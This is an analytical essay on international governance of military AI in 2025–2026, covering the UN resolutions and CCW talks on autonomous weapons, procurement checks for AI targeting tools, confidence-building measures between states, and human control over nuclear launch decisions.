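Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin judge that, except on autonomous weapons, many of the talks on AI and security remained exploratory in 2025. States were still agreeing on terms and listing concerns, and had hardly begun to devise concrete responses. They doubt that the political will and good faith needed to go further will appear soon.

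### The decisions of 2026

States met in Geneva for the exchanges on military AI on 15–17 June 2026. According to Just Security, most wanted a permanent and universal UN process, and many favoured an open-ended working group, which any member state can join. Several wanted to give it a few specific topics, such as how to design responsible systems.

The United States did not attend the exchanges. China attended and supported a new process. Russia, which had voted against holding the exchanges, brought a working paper and did not object to further dialogue, as long as it worked by consensus and included all the big powers. It proposed the UN Disarmament Commission as the venue. Just Security calls the proposal perhaps mischievous, because the commission decides by consensus and American objections had already kept it from meeting formally in 2026.

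The First Committee would vote on the military AI resolution in October, before the CCW's Review Conference decided the future of the GGE in November. The sponsors had to choose between proposing a new process immediately, which might disrupt or duplicate the Geneva talks, and waiting, which would delay it by a year.

Nguyen reports in *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (2026) that the First Committee approved the third military AI resolution on 30 October with 171 votes in favour. The text provides only for a "structured dialogue" on the responsible military use of AI, which is a firmer format than the informal exchanges in June but not the working group that many states had asked for. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* gives a count close to those of earlier years.

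The GGE finished its three-year mandate in the early hours of 5 September. Its final report includes a characterisation of LAWS, affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement, and restricts systems that cannot comply. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Russia, the United States and others succeeded in removing references to design and development, to ethical considerations, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. They also had the report's coverage narrowed from international law as a whole to IHL. States had disputed much of this in 2023, in some cases over the same words.

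By then 76 states supported moving to negotiations, including 70 of the CCW's 128 parties. At the Review Conference in November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations. The proposal had wide support but failed because the convention decides by consensus. Stop Killer Robots (2026) had pointed out in August that states could fall back on a procedural proposal under the convention if they failed to agree on a mandate. They did agree, but on a weakened mandate to "elaborate" an instrument.

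Opinions differ on the value of that mandate. The conference's chair, Julien Thöni, said that states had agreed to start drafting and now had to work out which weapons IHL would rule out and which they should regulate, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). That division is close to the two-tiered approach that Boulanin saw emerging in 2023. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but admitted that one could see the glass as half empty, ABC News reports. Guterres had wanted states to conclude a treaty by the end of 2026, when he leaves office.

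The Review Conference is the closest there has been to a test of Boulanin's argument. The GGE adopted a report and the CCW talks continue, so the case for moving to the Assembly never became urgent, but most CCW members did not get what they wanted. A forum that keeps producing small agreements may be harder to replace than one that collapses, because its defenders can always ask for more time, and the new mandate lasts until 2028.

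### Do parallel forums fragment the effort?

Critics of this arrangement say too many forums now deal with the same technology. Russia voted against the first military AI resolution in 2024, arguing that it would fragment existing processes such as the GGE and that it reflected the views of a non-inclusive group of states. Guterres's 2025 report records a similar worry about initiatives outside the UN, such as REAIM and the Political Declaration.

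Just Security makes the fullest case against scattered efforts to govern military AI, warning that they cause confusion and lose momentum, and that diplomats are already tired after recent UN working groups on biological weapons, cyber and outer space. States of all sizes struggle to take part properly in so many groups. The number of forums has continued to grow. At the June meeting, Kenya announced a fourth REAIM summit, to be held in Nairobi in April 2027, and in October UNIDIR announced a forum on military AI for people from every relevant sector. UNIDIR's director, Robin Geiss, was vague about what the forum would do, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026).

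Russia's version is hard to take at face value because it holds a veto in both venues it has proposed for military AI, the CCW in 2023 and the Disarmament Commission in 2026. The concern about workload is more serious, especially for small delegations.

The final text on autonomous weapons shrank because a few powerful states objected to particular provisions. They would have objected in a single forum too, so fragmentation does not explain the disappointing results. The GGE had its full time and, according to Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, used it for focused and constructive exchanges while the General Assembly held its own discussions.

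A different drawback of parallel forums is that states in one wait for the other. Austria and its partners did not ask for a new meeting in 2025, apparently because they did not want to get ahead of the GGE. Many governments also wanted to know the GGE's future before committing to a new process on military AI. For military AI, the separation has still been worthwhile. Since 2024 states have obtained a report, a first round of exchanges and a plan for a more structured dialogue. If they had moved the subject into the CCW, all of this would have required the consent of Russia, which voted against it.

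Just Security would prefer one universal UN process as the main forum, and suggests that a consensus rule might make the United States and Russia more willing to join. Such a rule would give up the main advantage that Boulanin saw in the Assembly. It might not bring in the United States, since Just Security considers it almost certain that the current administration would not engage directly with any UN process on military AI. Russia would be more likely to take part, and could block an outcome, as it can in the CCW.

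## Which norms and confidence-building measures he considers feasible

Boulanin's account of the 2023 talks in Geneva is the best evidence in his work of what states will accept, because he compares an ambitious draft with the text they agreed on. The Brazilian ambassador Flávio Soares Damico, who chaired the GGE that year, brought the draft to a five-day session in May. Every clause needed consensus, and Boulanin records who objected and why.

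| Subject | Chair's draft | Objections | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | Weapons that, once activated, identify, select, track and apply force to targets without further intervention | China found it unclear; Russia said the group had not discussed it enough | Dropped |
| Prohibition | No use if the weapon's effects in attacks cannot be anticipated and controlled | Russia wanted to delete the sentence | No use of weapons that are incapable of complying with IHL |
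| Reliability and explainability | Systems sufficiently predictable, reliable, understandable, explainable and traceable | The United States, the United Kingdom, Russia and Israel saw no basis for this in IHL | Dropped |
| Human control | Users able, where feasible, to interrupt, disable or otherwise control the weapon | The United States and the United Kingdom said IHL did not require this, or demand it of other weapons | "Control" is needed to uphold the law, without the word "human" |
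| Accountability | A responsible chain of command, design that allows others to attribute responsibility, user training, and mechanisms to report and investigate incidents | Russia said these were matters for each state; India criticised the language on responsibility and opposed the incident mechanism | Only training survived |

Boulanin calls the agreed prohibition "rather tautological", since it amounts to a promise not to use unlawful weapons. Austria, Cuba and Ecuador had wanted to ban any weapon that was not predictable, reliable, understandable, explainable and traceable, but the United States objected that international humanitarian law contains no such terms. Austria also regretted the loss of the word "human", but Boulanin thinks the text would otherwise have lost any explicit reference to control.

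Boulanin does not conclude from this which measures are feasible, but his account allows an inference. States accepted sentences that restate existing law, as well as training, which each state can carry out in its own way. They rejected procedures that could help others assign blame and new technical standards for weapons. A single objection could remove a clause, so the outcome shows what the most reluctant states would tolerate, and many others wanted more. However, it was not an isolated result, because the GGE cut much of the same language from its final report in September 2026.

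### Principles at home and abroad

Boulanin points out that the American and British objections on reliability and explainability conflicted with both governments' own policies. The 2020 US principles call for AI that is responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable, and the United Kingdom adopted a policy of "ambitious, safe and responsible" use in 2022.

Their argument from IHL has some basis, because IHL mainly governs how forces conduct an attack. A commander could in principle obey it while using a weapon whose inner workings no one can explain, as long as the commander knows the weapon's effects well enough. Austria and Mexico replied that states should not use IHL to block new requirements, because the CCW exists to develop the law further.

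That reply is persuasive, since the absence of a rule today does not show that it would be a bad one. The resistance more likely comes from governments wanting to keep control of commitments they may later wish to change, though Boulanin does not suggest this. A defence ministry can reinterpret or drop its own principle, whereas breaking an international rule gives other states grounds for complaint.

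This would also explain why both governments endorsed similar language in REAIM's Seoul Blueprint, which has no legal force.

### What a defence ministry can settle when it buys

Governments that prefer to apply these principles themselves need a practical stage at which to do so. Goussac and Boulanin argue in their February 2026 report that this stage is procurement, although they do not present it as a way around the deadlock in Geneva. They concentrate on AI for military operations, such as intelligence, command and weapons, and leave out logistics, health services and personnel management.

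Before soldiers use an AI system, the ministry buying it can decide how far users will be able to interpret its output, how they will oversee it, how the supplier will update it and what tests it must pass. Adding these features later may be costly or difficult. Goussac and Boulanin therefore want ministries to ask whether they need the AI at all, to be able to test suppliers' claims independently, and to make clear who is responsible for each decision.

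They divide a typical purchase into six phases: assessing the need, specifying technical requirements, seeking tenders, selecting a product, managing the contract and delivery, and reviewing the result. An invented example shows what the checks would involve. An army wants to buy a finished commercial tool that combines drone video with phone data and gives an analyst a ranked list of people as possible targets.

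Officials would first ask whether more analysts, or software that only sorts the video, could do the job, and whether the army has the staff to use the tool lawfully. They would then turn words such as "reliable" into acceptable error rates, confidence thresholds, documentation requirements and testing protocols, and publish what they expect of suppliers. These requirements come too late to shape the original design of an off-the-shelf product, but officials can still use them to reject an unsuitable tool or make the supplier change it.

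Even if the supplier reports its test results honestly, the army could learn very little from them about the tool's errors in a particular district. Suppose the supplier advertises 95 per cent accuracy, meaning that the tool correctly classifies 95 per cent of fighters and 95 per cent of civilians. In a district of 10,000 people, 100 of them fighters, it would flag 95 fighters and 495 civilians, so about 84 per cent of those flagged would be civilians. In a test with equal numbers of fighters and civilians, the figure would be only 5 per cent.

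The army, or an outside evaluator it trusts, would therefore test the tool on data from the places where the army expects to use it. Goussac and Boulanin say little about data management, except that the large datasets used in machine learning make harmful bias hard to find. The buyer could at least insist on knowing where the training data came from. Endorsers of the Political Declaration already accept that their own personnel should be able to audit data sources.

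They also say little about involving users before the purchase, but an earlier SIPRI study offers relevant advice. In *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues (2020) discuss the American Patriot system's attack on friendly forces during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and warn that human supervision can fail if operators lack training or a clear picture of the situation. They recommend user trials that measure operators' awareness. For the targeting tool, testers could slip false nominations into an exercise and count how many the analysts approve.

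Lawyers would also review the tool, preferably well before the army chooses it. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires the protocol's parties to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon, means or method of warfare in some or all circumstances. Goussac and Boulanin point out that some AI capabilities may not fit those terms, so a ministry could argue that software that only advises an analyst needs no review. Requiring a review by policy for any tool that helps choose targets would be safer.

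Many states may not be ready to review even the clear cases. Boulanin, Goussac and colleagues found in *Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that only 11 EU member states appeared to have a formal review process, and only five had published detailed information about it.

The contract then specifies what the supplier must deliver and prove, who is responsible for particular failures, and which documents the lawyers receive. It can also require a new assessment when the supplier changes the model. In the last phase, the army would compare the tool's performance in service with what the supplier promised in the contract.

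A ministry can publish its expectations of suppliers, its standard contract terms and its rules on legal review, but it is unlikely to publish test results for a particular targeting tool. Goussac and Boulanin also recommend that states' procurement rules refer explicitly to their commitments on responsible AI, and that states discuss procurement with one another. One of the venues they suggest is workshops under the Political Declaration, a process that had reportedly stopped the year before.

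### Speed and opacity

Companies and many armed forces object that procurement already takes too long. Palantir and Anduril, two American defence technology firms, told a British parliamentary inquiry that developers measure AI product timelines in weeks or months. The F-35 fighter, by contrast, went from concept in the mid-1990s to first deliveries in 2011. In Ukraine, an advantage from new AI can disappear within months as the enemy adapts, so a slow check puts armed forces at a disadvantage.

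Goussac and Boulanin reply that speed and responsibility need not conflict. Ministries are already working more closely with suppliers and could use those conversations to question whether they need a product. Clear requirements could also save both sides from later rounds of questions. This is plausible, but the three countries they examine do not yet prove it:

- Ukraine's Brave1 marketplace lets military units choose from more than 1,000 products. These reportedly go through legal and ethical review, but few details of the process are public.
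- The US Replicator initiative aimed to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months under existing ethical policies. The authors found no public explanation of how thorough review would fit that schedule.
- The United Kingdom now allows at most five years for equipment programmes and three for digital ones. Its new procurement model does not spell out how the commitment to responsible AI applies.

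Engineers can test an aircraft or missile against fixed standards because it behaves predictably. Machine-learning systems are harder to test because they are opaque. They can fail in ways that tests do not reveal, engineers may be unable to trace the cause, and an update can make earlier results out of date. Goussac and Boulanin suggest independent testing, monitoring in service, and contracts that provide for repeated assessment. They cite the United Kingdom's AI Model Arena, a pilot platform launched in November 2025 that compares models against the defence ministry's benchmarks. Such testing requires expertise, and SIPRI lists a shortage of AI-literate personnel among the main difficulties in buying military AI.

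None of this settles which software changes should trigger a new legal review. Boulanin and colleagues raised that question in November 2020, and Goussac and Boulanin still offered no rule in 2026. They also ask whether a ministry should wait until a system meets existing standards of assurance or devise new standards for AI, but they don't choose. For the targeting tool, waiting seems right, because a wrong nomination can kill a civilian and the army can keep using analysts in the meantime. Accepting more uncertainty is easier to justify where a failure would mainly damage or destroy equipment.

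### Measures between states

National checks do little to reassure a rival that cannot see them. In the June 2020 study, Boulanin and colleagues observe that a state cannot tell from outside whether an opponent's air defences run on fixed rules or machine learning. It may overestimate what the opponent can do and conclude that a system that does not yet work threatens its own nuclear deterrent.

Boulanin and his co-authors favour confidence-building measures as a practical compromise between treaties and unilateral action, because states can agree on them without making them legally binding. A treaty can take decades to negotiate and end up with only the terms every state will accept. A state acting alone can move quickly, but it can reverse course just as easily and others may not follow.

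Boulanin and colleagues consider universal promises never to use nuclear weapons first one of the most effective ways to prevent escalation, but highly unlikely. They also call it unrealistic, given the politics of 2020, to hope that Russia and the United States would take their nuclear weapons off high alert. Participants in their workshops largely agreed that limiting the development of military AI the way treaties limit missiles was neither feasible nor desirable. The measures in the table are much less demanding than any of these.

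| Measure | Proposed by | What states would do | What others could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published strategies | Boulanin and colleagues, June 2020; Boulanin and colleagues, November 2020 | Explain how their forces intend to use AI, and what they rule out | The documents, but not whether forces follow them |
| Points of contact | Boulanin and colleagues, June 2020 | Name someone who can explain military AI policy to other governments | Whether that person answers |
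| Notice of activities | Boulanin and colleagues, June 2020 | Announce exercises, tests or seabed exploration that others could misread | Whether the activity matches the notice |
| Shared legal-review practice | Boulanin and colleagues, November 2020 | Compare methods and past reviews, initially within the EU | Published procedures and guidance |
| Joint research on testing | Boulanin and colleagues, June 2020 | Develop methods to certify that AI systems are safe to use | Shared methods and published results |

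Governments have since adopted some of these ideas, though there is no evidence that they did so because of SIPRI. In 2020, France was the only EU member with a public strategy on military AI. The United Kingdom published one in 2022 and Canada in 2024. The endorsers of REAIM's 2026 text encouraged national focal points. Each British command now has a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who oversees internal processes and is not a contact for foreign governments.

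Experts met in Sydney in 2024 and in Geneva in 2025 to discuss how to conduct legal reviews of autonomous weapons. Technical cooperation is easier among allies. *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Su, Chernavskikh and Wan, 2025) describes work by Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States on common algorithms and data exchange. Such cooperation does little to build trust between rivals, which was the purpose of the joint research proposed in 2020.

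The EU seems to have moved slowly. In November 2020, Boulanin and colleagues asked it to consider how its civilian AI guidelines might apply to armed forces. In May 2025, Romansky (2025), an analyst at the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, was still calling for the EU to harmonise civilian and military regulation. She also saw confidence-building measures as a way past the deadlock in global talks.

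At their Washington summit on 24 September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi gave priority to a hotline for reporting AI incidents and set a November deadline for a technical dialogue, according to SIPRI's *Building on progress in China–USA talks on AI* (2026). Lora Saalman and Fei Su, who wrote the June 2020 study with Boulanin, wrote this essay without him. Trade officials and company executives played a larger part than at the earlier Biden–Xi summits, so the hotline may mainly cover civilian AI.

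Two rivals could pursue a hotline even though the GGE had failed to keep a clause on reporting and investigating incidents. A likely reason is that a government can use a hotline to clear up a misunderstanding without accepting an investigation or blame. Each side will know whether the other uses it, but outsiders will learn little about its use unless the two governments publish a record.

### Human control over nuclear launch

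Everyone at the workshops for the June 2020 study was uncomfortable with using AI to fully automate nuclear command and control. Boulanin and colleagues thought it "not impossible to imagine" that states could agree to prohibit this. Nuclear-armed states could accept such a ban more easily because it would leave them free to use AI elsewhere in their forces.

This recommendation has won the most prominent political support of any in the study. France, the United Kingdom and the United States jointly committed to human control in 2022, and Su and colleagues note that Pakistan joined them in endorsing the same wording in the Seoul Blueprint. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi jointly stressed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States had also urged Russia to make such a commitment, with little success by early 2025.

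According to Su and colleagues, the United States dropped its nuclear measure from the Political Declaration because consultations with allies suggested that the subject needed "much more discussion". This explanation is much vaguer than the other one, the worry about legitimising nuclear weapons, but is compatible with it.

Support has probably been easier to win because the wording leaves so much undefined. Su and colleagues point out that the Blueprint does not define "human control and involvement", and that nuclear-armed states have different procedures for authorising a launch. A leader could also remain formally in control but order a launch because of a false AI warning. Su and colleagues want states to discuss how much control humans need and where to set limits on AI in related systems.

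Boulanin and colleagues argue that humans should interpret warnings as well as authorise launches. They draw this lesson from Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who concluded in 1983 that an early-warning alarm made no sense. They recommend keeping early-warning systems separate from launch systems, with people as the link between them. They also want warning systems to use different sensors and algorithms trained on different data, so that each can check the others. In their view, no state should launch on the basis of a single source.

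The main weakness of a ban on automatic modes in command systems is verification. Inspectors would have to examine a system's code to confirm that it has no such mode, and Boulanin and colleagues think a nuclear-armed state is unlikely to allow that. They suggest that states might have to accept a ban without a verification protocol, as they did in the 1972 Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention. Short of a ban, a government could explain how it keeps humans in control of early warning. Rivals could not confirm the explanation, but they could question its details and notice if it changed.
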